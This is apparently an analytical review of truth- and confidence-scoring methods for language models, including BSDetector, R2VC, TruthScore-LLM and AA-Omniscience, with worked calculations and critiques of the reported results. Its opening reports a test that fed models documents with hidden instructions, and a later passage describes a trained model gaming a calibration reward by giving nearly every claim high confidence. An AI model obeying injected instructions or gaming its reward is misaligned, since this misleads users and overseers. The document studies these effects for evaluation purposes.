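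Jiang and colleagues tested this on 2,399 questions from two datasets. Each question came with four reliable documents, a very short correct one, one with a plausible false answer, and one with hidden instructions for the language model.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
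| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that the hidden instructions could easily mislead, so a current model might gain less. The method cost about seven cents per question. Another test added four documents that contradicted every claim. Majority scoring favored these documents, while Truthful Text Summarization scored them near zero, as expected from the subtraction.

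The proofs assume that pages' positions on a claim are independent of one another, given whether the claim is true. Copying violates this assumption. Suppose half the claims are true and three pages copy their positions from a source that guesses at random. Any two copies agree 100% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different claims, so each pair scores 0.5. Two independent pages that are each right 90% of the time score only 0.32. In a pool of the three copies and two such independent pages, each copy averages (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/4 = 0.25 and each independent page averages (0.32 + 3 × 0)/4 = 0.08. All five pass the threshold, and the copies rank above the independent pages.

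The experiments can't reveal this weakness because the four reliable documents were all paraphrases of one reference answer, which was correct. Four paraphrases of a wrong answer would have agreed with one another just as well.

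## Scoring the model's own confidence: BSDetector

Because repeated answers from one language model all come from the same training, they can agree without being independent, just as copied web pages can. Confidence is still a popular basis for truth scores because it needs neither documents nor source ratings. BSDetector, published in 2024, is an early example that combines two confidence measures in a weighted sum.

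### Three ways to read confidence

A model can state its confidence by giving a number or choosing an option such as "correct" or "not sure". In a variant called P(True), a program shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability that the model assigns to the word "True".

Token probabilities can be used to measure a model's confidence without asking it a further question. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so programs often use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.41 and the geometric mean is 0.74. Both numbers apply to only one wording of an answer, and a model that gives the year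 1515 every time may still divide its probability between "1515" and "in 1515". Some providers also withhold token probabilities.

A program can estimate any model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking how well the answers agree. It sets the model's "temperature" above zero so that the model chooses its words partly at random. Semantic entropy, a common measure of disagreement, groups answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form it is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all give the same year, and 0.80 if seven give 1515, two give 1514 and one gives 1492. The drawback is that ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one.

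### BSDetector's two formulas

Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, designed BSDetector for models that reveal only their text. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question at temperature 0. This is the answer that BSDetector scores.
2. The model answers five more times at temperature 1, with an instruction to explain each answer step by step.
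3. A small program trained to detect contradictions compares each new answer with the original. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 minus the probability of a contradiction, and let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. The similarity is *o*ᵢ = α*s*ᵢ + (1 − α)*r*ᵢ, and the agreement *O* is the average of the five similarities.
4. The model judges twice whether its original answer is correct. "Correct" counts 1, "not sure" 0.5 and "incorrect" 0. The self-assessment *S* is the average.
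5. The final confidence is *C* = β*O* + (1 − β)*S*.

Chen and Mueller fixed the weights at α = 0.8 and β = 0.7 in their experiments, without explaining the choice or reporting a search for better values. They also write that β should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-assessment, but β multiplies agreement, so a larger β gives self-assessment less weight.

Suppose the contradiction program gives *s* = 0.95 for identical answers and 0.10 for conflicting ones. The model repeats answer A all five times but then rates it "not sure" once and "incorrect" once. It repeats answer B only three times out of five but rates it "correct" both times.

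| Answer | Agreement *O* | Self-assessment *S* | Score with β = 0.7 | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.960 | 0.25 | 0.747 | 0.605 |
| B | 0.608 | 1.00 | 0.726 | 0.804 |

If a company sends every answer that scores below 0.7 to a human reviewer, both answers pass with the published weight. With equal weights, A goes to the reviewer. The two answers also switch rank at β = 0.68, very close to the published value.

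Chen and Mueller added self-assessment partly to catch nonsense that a model repeats consistently, but its weight of 0.3 limits how far it can lower the score. An answer with perfect agreement scores 0.70 even if the model rates it incorrect both times.

The term for identical answers, *r*ᵢ, creates a different problem. A long answer almost never comes back word for word, so *r*ᵢ is 0, *O* can't exceed 0.8, and the final score can't exceed 0.86. A one-word answer can reach 1. A score of 0.85 is therefore close to the maximum for a paragraph but unremarkable for a one-word answer such as a year.

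In one experiment, using the contradiction score alone (equivalent to α = 1) lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06 on all four tests. On CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, simple word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.769 for BSDetector. Word overlap between one-word answers is the same as *r*ᵢ, so a much smaller α might have worked better on CSQA.

### Discrimination without calibration

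The original evaluation appears under the heading "Calibration of uncertainty estimates", but it reports only AUROC, which measures discrimination. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now long obsolete:

| Test | Plain agreement | Self-assessment | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
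| CSQA (common sense) | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

BSDetector ranked answers better than either simple method on every test. Part of this advantage came from its instruction to reason step by step, which plain agreement lacked. Without that instruction, BSDetector's AUROC on GSM8K fell to 0.837, about the same as self-assessment alone. Much of its success in mathematics therefore came from checking a quick answer against five worked-out ones. This check may help less with models that reason before every answer.

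Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested BSDetector and other methods on newer models and reported the missing calibration results in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. In the runs below, the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

| Model and test | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
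| DeepSeek-V3, TriviaQA | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval (programming) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Giving every answer an uninformative score of 0.5 would produce a Brier score of 0.25, and two of these results are much worse than that. On trivia, BSDetector was far better at ranking Qwen's answers than Llama's, but its calibration error was almost four times as large for Qwen. No single correction would fix the scores for all these models and tests.

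In this comparison, Deg and EigV performed best on average across seven measures for the small Qwen and Llama models. Both treat the sampled answers as a network and measure how closely they are connected in meaning. BSDetector came in the third tier, with other methods that ask the model to judge itself.

Chen and Mueller developed BSDetector at the software company Cleanlab, which also sells a product that adds token probabilities to agreement and self-assessment. In the product's guide, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, Cleanlab warns that score levels can differ between datasets and settings, and advises users to look at the ranking first and choose a threshold for each application. The sample code uses 0.5, with a note to adjust it. The lowest score on the guide's space trivia was 0.52, so a threshold of 0.5 would have let through answers with an invented brand of sunscreen for astronauts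 and a chimpanzee that reached the Moon.

### No method leads everywhere

The software library TruthTorchLM makes it easier to compare such scores on the same answers. Yaldiz and colleagues tested 16 methods on trivia, school mathematics and claims from biographies. BSDetector wasn't among them, but methods based on similar signals were. The table gives the AUROCs of four methods for GPT-4o-mini and their ranks among 13 methods on trivia and 12 on the other tests.

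| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS (token probabilities, trained on labeled answers) | 0.852 (1st) | 0.840 (2nd) | 0.640 (11th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.836 (2nd) | 0.652 (12th) | 0.717 (1st) |
| MultiLLMCollab (several models together) | 0.778 (tied 10th) | 0.933 (1st) | 0.671 (tied 4th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.813 (6th) | 0.735 (tied 9th) | 0.681 (2nd) |

Stated confidence was the best method for biographies and the worst for mathematics. Rankings varied similarly across tasks for Llama-3 8B, an open model. LARS ranked first on both sets of short answers, while stated confidence ranked first on biographies but 13th of 15 in mathematics.

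The ranks for biographies exaggerate the differences between methods, since all 12 scored between 0.635 and 0.717 for GPT-4o-mini. These close scores don't explain LARS's drop from 0.852 to 0.640, but faulty labels may explain part of it. SAFE labeled the biography claims, and a verifier's mistakes make any score look worse at separating true claims from false ones.

Checking answers against documents didn't always work better than measuring the model's confidence. On trivia, a method that used Google Search scored 0.779 for GPT-4o-mini, below semantic entropy and seven other methods.

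Yaldiz and colleagues recommend testing several methods on one's own task, calibrating their scores to a common scale and averaging them. They compare methods by AUROC and another measure of ranking, so their results don't show which method gives the best probabilities.

### Training a model to state confidence for each claim

These methods all score a finished answer. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) instead trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to attach a confidence to each claim as it writes. Their method, CURE, has the model list its atomic claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. VeriScore checks the claims, and another language model raises the confidence of supported claims and lowers that of unsupported ones. Further training makes the model more likely to produce the corrected version than the original. Both versions contain the same claims, so this step trains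 only the confidence. A final stage rewards supported claims without changing how the model assigns confidence.

On FactBench, a set of prompts for long answers, AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration got worse. ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.268, while AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang read the untrained model's confidence from its token probabilities. They attribute the untrained model's better calibration on biographies to its low accuracy, which happened to match its uniformly low confidence.

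Even on FactBench, the trained model's confidence scores work poorly as probabilities. VeriScore found support for 84.4% of the model's claims, so giving every claim a confidence of 0.844 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.13. The model's confidence scores produced a worse Brier score of 0.195. They are more useful for deciding which claims to drop, which is how Liu and Wang use them. Because the training labels come from VeriScore, the model also learns to give low confidence to true claims when VeriScore's search finds no support for them.

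Liu and Wang first tried rewarding supported claims and good calibration together. The model learned to give nearly every claim high confidence, with about 95% of its scores above 0.9. This shortcut is hard to see in the Brier score because most claims were supported anyway. One jointly trained version had a Brier score of 0.181, better than CURE's 0.195, although its AUROC was only 0.612.

*Only Say What You Know* takes a simpler approach, in which the model labels each step of its reasoning "reliable" or "unreliable" and bases its answer on the reliable steps. Luo and colleagues created the training labels by checking the claims in each step with VeriScore. The average VeriScore F1 over five sets of prompts rose from 65.6 to 70.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain when it was likely to be wrong lowered its score to 30.2, because it left out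 too many correct claims. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not how often a step labeled "reliable" was right.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Agreement between BSDetector's samples measures how stable an answer is, and a false answer can be perfectly stable. If a model has learned the wrong year for the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault, it will give that year in all five samples. It will probably also rate the year as correct, since it uses the same faulty knowledge to evaluate it, so the score will be close to 1.

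Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model knows the answer to 700, has learned a falsehood for 100, and guesses on the other 200, getting 20 right. When asked again, it repeats what it has learned but varies its guesses. Accepting only the stable answers raises accuracy from 72% to 87.5% and removes all 180 wrong guesses, but none of the 100 learned falsehoods. The AUROC is a respectable 0.81. A developer could even calibrate the score perfectly by assigning 0.875 to every stable answer and 0.1 to every unstable one, but the learned falsehoods would still have the same score as the truths the model knows.

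Real models make many such errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked more than 22,000 factual questions of five pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The further training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35, for example from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error in an instruction-trained model, 68.4% of the errors recurred identically.

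Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in instruction-trained ones, which is barely better than chance. This can't be true of every model and test, since Yaldiz and colleagues measured about 0.80 on trivia for both Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues tested only small models and included many questions about obscure subjects, where learned falsehoods may be more common.

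Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude more broadly that methods for detecting false answers "detect consistency, not correctness". Consistency also depends on how the question is asked. On some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT, they found inconsistency above 50%. A correct answer can therefore get a low agreement score if the model gives it only for some prompts.

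Defenders of confidence scores can reply that many errors are guesses. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a 2025 survey, the main hypothesis of uncertainty estimation is that high uncertainty means the model is guessing. Huang and colleagues' own figures support the reply. The instruction-trained Qwen3-8B made 13,761 errors, but gave only 13% of them with confidence. Accepting only answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95 would have raised accuracy from 38% to 74%, but would also have rejected 39% of the correct answers.

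This benefit doesn't extend to choosing between models, since the less accurate models in the 5,000-claim test were more confident. Sampling more answers from the same model also doesn't remove many of its confident errors. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, voting among ten answers eliminated 6.8% of these errors while keeping 97.4% of the correct answers. Finding the rest requires information the model doesn't have, such as a document or an answer from a model with different training.

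## A weighted verification score with a fitted calibrator: R2VC

R2VC (retrieve, reason, verify and calibrate) is a fact-checking system in which one language model works from retrieved documents and a second model, with different training, checks the result (Dixit and Pandey, 2026). It searches Wikipedia for evidence, generates 16 candidate verdicts on a claim and scores each with a weighted sum. A fitted calibrator then turns the score and several other signals into a probability.

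### From a claim to 16 verdicts

R2VC answers True, False or Uncertain, with a one-sentence reason, citations and a confidence. It first searches English Wikipedia paragraphs in two ways, by matching words and by matching meaning. Each search returns up to 200 passages. R2VC rescales each search's scores to a range of 0 to 1, takes a weighted average of each passage's two scores and keeps the 24 passages with the highest averages.

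Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B, a small open language model, then writes the 16 candidate verdicts. For each one, it gets a random 16 of the 24 passages and a different setting for randomness, so the candidates differ in evidence as well as wording.

Dixit and Pandey had trained this model on VitaminC, a dataset of claims paired with evidence sentences. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built it largely from edits to Wikipedia (*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, 2021). Often a sentence supports a claim before an edit and refutes it afterward, or the reverse, so a model can't learn to judge such claims from their wording alone.

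### The verifier score

The verifier is an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. For each passage behind a candidate, it gives the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. R2VC combines these with three checks on the candidate's label and citations:

score = 0.6 × entailment + 0.2 × coverage − 0.3 × max(0, contradiction − entailment) + 0.1 × consistency + 0.1 × alignment − 0.1 × (1 − citation validity).

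Every signal lies between 0 and 1, so the score can range from −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 to 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0. A probability can't be negative, and Dixit and Pandey say that the score isn't a calibrated probability.

The table works through one candidate, first with the published weights and then with 0.1 of weight moved from coverage to entailment.

| Signal | What it measures | Value | Published weights | 0.1 moved |
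|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Highest entailment probability for any passage | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Coverage | Average of the six highest entailment probabilities | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Contradiction | Highest contradiction probability for any passage | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | Agreement between the candidate's label and the verifier's | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Alignment | Overlap between cited passages and those with the most entailment | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
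| Citation validity | Best match in words and numbers between claim and passage | 0.6 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Total | | | 0.54 | 0.58 |

(Consistency can be 0, 0.5 or 1, but the paper doesn't define the middle value. A candidate with consistency 1 and alignment 0 would get the same totals.)

R2VC returns "Uncertain" if the score is below 0.55, so this candidate fails with the published weights. With the other weights it passes, and the system answers if the calibrated confidence is at least 0.60.

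Coverage cannot exceed entailment, because it averages the highest entailment probability with five lower ones. Moving weight from coverage to entailment therefore never lowers a score, and it raises the score most when only one passage supports the claim. It is debatable whether such claims deserve a lower score, since Wikipedia may mention an obscure fact only once, but a single match is also more likely to be a verifier's mistake.

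The paper contains no measured evidence for the weights or the cut-offs. Its appendix has tables for different weights and cut-offs, but according to their captions, they contain placeholder values.

The printed formula also fails on refuted claims. If a passage plainly contradicts a claim and the candidate correctly says "False", entailment and coverage are close to 0 and contradiction is close to 1, so the score is at most about −0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.1. R2VC would then answer "Uncertain" to every plainly refuted claim. It could not have reached its published accuracy of 84.7% on FEVER, a large set of claims about Wikipedia topics, because too many of those claims are refuted. The program probably measures support for the candidate's verdict instead of support for the claim, which is consistent with the paper's pseudocode, where the verifier receives the verdict.

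### Fitting the calibrator

The calibrator is a logistic regression with seven inputs:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₇*x*₇)).

The inputs are the verifier score, the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens, the share of candidates with the same label, the number of passages, the length of the reason, consistency and alignment. Dixit and Pandey ran the system on 10,000 labeled VitaminC examples that they had set aside, then fitted *b* and the seven weights to predict whether each chosen verdict matched the label. The result *p* is the probability that the verdict is right. If R2VC answers "False" with *p* = 0.9, the claim has at most a 10% chance of being true.

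Unlike Platt scaling, R2VC's calibrator can improve the ranking, because it adds information that the verifier score lacks, such as agreement among the candidates. R2VC also uses *p* to choose between candidates, so the calibrator affects both the verdict a user gets and the confidence attached to it.

The regression can partly correct the hand-chosen weights. Consistency and alignment enter it both through the verifier score and separately, so the fit can give them any overall weight. Entailment and coverage enter only through the verifier score, so their weights stay at a ratio of 3 to 1.

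The 0.55 cut-off applies to the raw score, so the hand-chosen weights still fully affect which candidates pass it. Suppose the regression gives the verifier score a weight of 5. Raising the score from 0.54 to 0.58 then multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by e^0.2, or 1.22, which would move *p* from 0.60 to 0.65. At the raw cut-off, the same change decides whether the user gets an answer, because a candidate with a verifier score of 0.54 fails even if its calibrated confidence is 0.9. Using only the cut-off on *p* would base this decision on a quantity fitted to outcomes.

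The examples used to fit the calibrator also differ from FEVER's. Dixit and Pandey describe VitaminC as having three labels, including one for insufficient evidence. But their training, validation and test sets have 317,672, 54,012 and 47,929 examples, which match the numbers of supported and refuted pairs that Schuster and colleagues report. So the calibrator was probably fitted without any claims that had insufficient evidence, while FEVER has many. The fitting data isn't entirely unrelated to FEVER, though, because Schuster and colleagues made a third of VitaminC's pairs from FEVER examples.

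R2VC's reported calibration is somewhat worse on data less like its calibrator's training data. ECE rises from 0.0125 on FEVER to 0.035 on HoVer, where claims require facts from several articles and accuracy is 61.4%. An ECE of 0.035 is still low for a calibrator fitted on other data, given how often recalibration maps fail on new topics.

### What the calibrator changed on FEVER

Dixit and Pandey also built the system up step by step. The last steps on FEVER were:

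| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, no verifier-based selection | 76.24% | 0.093 | 0.0140 |
| With verifier-based selection | 77.48% | 0.161 | 0.0312 |
| With selection and calibrator (full system) | 84.71% | 0.083 | 0.0125 |

Removing the calibrator from the full system nearly doubles the Brier score, from 0.083 to 0.161, and raises ECE from 0.0125 to 0.0312. Dixit and Pandey present this as one of the calibrator's main benefits. But the first row shows that the Brier score was only 0.093 before they added the weighted verifier score, so most of the calibrator's improvement reverses the increase from that addition. The Brier score probably rises because R2VC without a calibrator converts the weighted score into a confidence using a fixed function not fitted to outcomes.

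The remaining improvement, from 0.093 to 0.083, comes from higher accuracy. Between the first and last rows, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition falls from 0.181 to 0.130, which alone would lower the Brier score by 0.051. The Brier score falls by only 0.010, and both versions have a small calibration error, so resolution must have dropped, from roughly 0.09 to 0.05. If the figures are right, the full system gives more correct answers, but its confidence is worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

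The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because "Uncertain" can mean either that the evidence is insufficient or that R2VC has withheld a verdict. FEVER's scoring counts both as correct when the label is "not enough info", so some of the seven-point gain from the calibrator may come from withheld answers. A user who wants to know how often a "True" or "False" from R2VC is right would need the accuracy of those answers alone and the share of claims that receive one.

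The appendix gives different results for what looks like the same comparison. The Brier score there is 0.13 without the calibrator and 0.10 with it, an improvement of 0.03 instead of 0.078.

The appendix also compares ways of choosing among the 16 candidates. On FEVER claims, a majority vote was right 78.1% of the time, choosing by verifier score was right 80.3% of the time, and the full system was right 84.7% of the time. Using 16 candidates takes about 20 seconds per claim, while a single candidate takes 1.5 seconds and is right 78.1% of the time.

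### Confident errors from the wrong page

Dixit and Pandey classified 250 of R2VC's errors by hand. Failed retrieval was the largest category, and most of these failures involved a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. They were also the errors that R2VC made with the most confidence.

Neither the verifier score nor the calibrator can detect such a mistake. Suppose a claim gives the birth year of a chemist, and the search returns the biography of a footballer with the same name. The verifier finds a clear contradiction. The candidates agree, because they all draw on the same 24 passages, and they cite the passage that the verifier relied on. Every signal is the same as for a well-supported verdict on the right person, so the calibrator assigns the same high confidence. Source ratings, which R2VC doesn't use, wouldn't help either, since both biographies are on Wikipedia.

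Claims with insufficient or ambiguous evidence produced the errors with the lowest confidence. A confidence cut-off works well against these errors but lets most of the wrong-page errors through.

The 250 errors don't show how common each type is, because Dixit and Pandey sampled evenly across levels of confidence, verifier scores, labels and datasets, so rare types could be overrepresented. When they gave R2VC the correct documents in a separate test, its accuracy on FEVER rose only from 84.7% to 86.8%, or about 14% fewer errors. Wrong pages may therefore cause the most misleading errors but only a minority of all errors.

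In most of the 250 cases, R2VC answered "Uncertain" although the claim had a clear label. It confused true with false less often. Poorly set confidence levels or cut-offs were the second-largest category, so a correct candidate that misses the cut-off at 0.54 is an example of a common failure.

In other errors, the verifier labelled contradiction as support, or the reverse. Numbers are a known difficulty for such models. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained a model on claims with altered numbers and tested it on VitaminC. The model labelled "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". When one sentence supported a claim and a nearly identical one refuted it, the model labelled the refuting sentence as support in 31.5% of cases. Training on VitaminC itself reduced this to 2.5%. R2VC's citation validity is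 a weak safeguard here, because a passage with one wrong figure can still match nearly all of the claim's words.

### Checking the VitaminC figures

On VitaminC, Dixit and Pandey report an accuracy of 99.78%, an ECE of 0.0077 and a Brier score of 0.073. Under the usual definitions, the three figures can't all come from the same predictions.

Let *s* be the confidence in a verdict, and let *y* be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which gives a minimum for mean confidence. The Brier score can't exceed the mean absolute error, since squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. A right verdict has an absolute error of 1 − *s*, and a wrong one has an error of at most 1. Therefore:

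mean *s* ≥ 0.9978 − 0.0077 = 0.9901

Brier ≤ mean |*s* − *y*| ≤ (1 − 0.9901) + (1 − 0.9978) ≈ 0.012.

The reported score is six times this limit. The version of R2VC built on another model, Qwen3-8B, has the same problem. With an accuracy of 99.21% and an ECE of 0.0095, its Brier score can be at most 0.025, but the paper reports 0.081.

Common definitions of the Brier score do not explain the discrepancy. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that the original definition runs from 0 to 2 and that modern users divide by the number of classes. Adding the squared errors for all three labels without dividing would at most double the limit, to 0.024. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares three multiclass versions of the score, and all three would stay within 0.024 here. Unless one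 of the figures is a mistake, the R2VC paper must use a less common definition or calculate ECE and the Brier score on different samples. For example, one figure might leave out the verdicts that R2VC withheld.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe earlier checks of this kind in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. They test whether any set of right and wrong predictions could produce the accuracy and other scores in a paper. The tests allow for rounding and involve no statistical guesswork, so a failure proves that either the scores or the assumed set-up is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

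The accuracy of 99.78% is puzzling too. Dixit and Pandey write that R2VC receives only the claim and finds its own evidence. But VitaminC often contains the same claim twice, once with a sentence that supports it and once with a sentence that refutes it. A system that gets only the claim must give the same answer both times, apart from random variation. In the numerical part of VitaminC that Aarnes and Setty used, 5,227 such pairs make up most of the 11,887 examples, so such a system could be right on at most 56%. R2VC must have received VitaminC's own evidence sentences, in which case the test bypassed the search for evidence. With those sentences, a model that Aarnes and Setty trained on VitaminC reached 98.05%.

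The appendix gives a lower accuracy for VitaminC, 97.51%, with an ECE of about 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.08. These figures also fail the check, because the Brier score should be no higher than about 0.06. In the step-by-step table, each of the first four additions raises accuracy by 1.99 or 2.00 points on VitaminC and by 1.69 or 1.70 points on FEVER. Such regular gains would be surprising in measured results.

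The VitaminC figures are therefore no evidence that R2VC is well calibrated. The FEVER figures pass the same check, but only because lower accuracy gives a much looser limit of about 0.32. They deserve some caution until someone else reproduces them.

### Default penalties without a calibrator: TruthScore-LLM

Many developers will use a ready-made score instead of fitting their own. Mostafa (2026), in *TruthScore-LLM*, offers an open-source Python package that splits an answer into claims, looks for evidence on each and returns a truth score between 0 and 1. The default settings include three penalties and two cut-offs:

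| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Penalty for the share of unsupported claims | 0.22 |
| Penalty for contradictions | 0.18 |
| Penalty for overconfident wording | 0.14 |
| Lowest score for "ACCEPT" | 0.72 |
| Lowest score for "QUALIFIED" | 0.52 |

Answers that score below 0.52 get the decision "REFUSE". Suppose the package subtracts the first penalty, 0.22, multiplied by the share of unsupported claims, and an answer would otherwise score 0.80. If a quarter of its claims are unsupported, it scores 0.80 − 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.745 and gets "ACCEPT". If half are unsupported, it scores 0.69 and gets "QUALIFIED". With a penalty of 0.15, the answer with half its claims unsupported would score 0.725 and still get "ACCEPT".

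The project's documentation cites no labeled data to support these precise-looking settings. It advises users to calibrate on their own data before relying on the score for important decisions.

The evidence affects the score at least as much as the penalties do. By default, the package checks claims against a small set of demonstration passages that come with it, so a true answer on any other subject will usually score badly. Users can switch to Wikipedia or supply their own documents, and they can replace the default verifier, which relies on similarity of wording, with a language model. The cut-offs may need adjusting after any of these changes.

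A new version of the package can also change what a score means. The example settings for an earlier version of *TruthScore-LLM*, from 2025, used a weighted sum with 0.5 for evidence, 0.3 for consistency, 0.15 for coverage and 0.05 for confident language. The cut-offs were 0.80 and 0.60, so a score of 0.75 meant "QUALIFIED", but it means "ACCEPT" under the current defaults. Confident language raised the score in that version, whereas the current one penalizes wording that is too confident.

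Users could add a fitted calibrator, as R2VC does. The package returns the total score along with its component signals, which include the share of unsupported claims, the number of contradictions and the coverage. With several hundred answers that people have checked, a user could fit a logistic regression to these signals and test the resulting probabilities on further answers. The fit would replace the default penalties with weights based on outcomes for that user's questions, evidence and verifier.

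## Scoring whole models with a penalty for wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

When a system such as R2VC withholds a verdict, evaluators must decide how to score the missing answer. If "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing can't lower a model's score. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test from the firm Artificial Analysis, gives a whole model a truth score by adding a point for each right answer, subtracting a point for each wrong one and giving 0 for abstaining.

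### Questions and grades

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation and law to medicine and programming. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous, too easy or answerable only by someone who knew a particular document. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract law case by adding the court and the year. Models answer without documents or web search. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

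Another language model compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place:

| Grade | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | Not certain without checking a source |

Some boundaries between grades are conventions. Under the original grading instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, while "25" is partially correct when the reference answer is 24.8. A model that says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but names two philosophers who might have, is graded "not attempted" even if one of the names is right. If 3% of a model's answers moved from partially correct to incorrect, its net score would fall by three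 points.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others, according to its methodology page. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers. Models score two points lower on average than on the old questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports, so small differences between scores on the two versions mean little.

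### Two denominators

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The three measures are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. A model with that rate answers about 30% of all questions wrongly if its accuracy is 50% (0.59 × 50%), and about 15% if its accuracy is 75% (0.59 × 25%).

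The 59% figure is for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports it along with 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the current leader by net score, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be about 12/21, or 57%.

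Because of rounding, that rate could be from 51% to 63%. It was also calculated from only the 630 or so questions that the model didn't get right, so it has a standard error of about two points. Claude Fable 5.2 and the two OpenAI models may therefore guess about equally often when they don't know the answer.

The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with three older models. The shares of wrong answers, the net score for GPT-5, and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures.

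| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Version 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Version 1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Version 1 | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | Version 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score when the test appeared in November 2025. A year later, the leading model gives far fewer wrong answers, although its hallucination rate is probably higher. The improvement comes from greater knowledge, and it came despite slightly harder questions.

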